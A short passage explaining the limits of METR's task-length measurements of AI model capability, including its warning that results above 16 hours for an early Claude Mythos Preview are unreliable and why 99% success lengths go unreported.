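Measuring the newest models requires tasks of that kind. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also doesn't report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.
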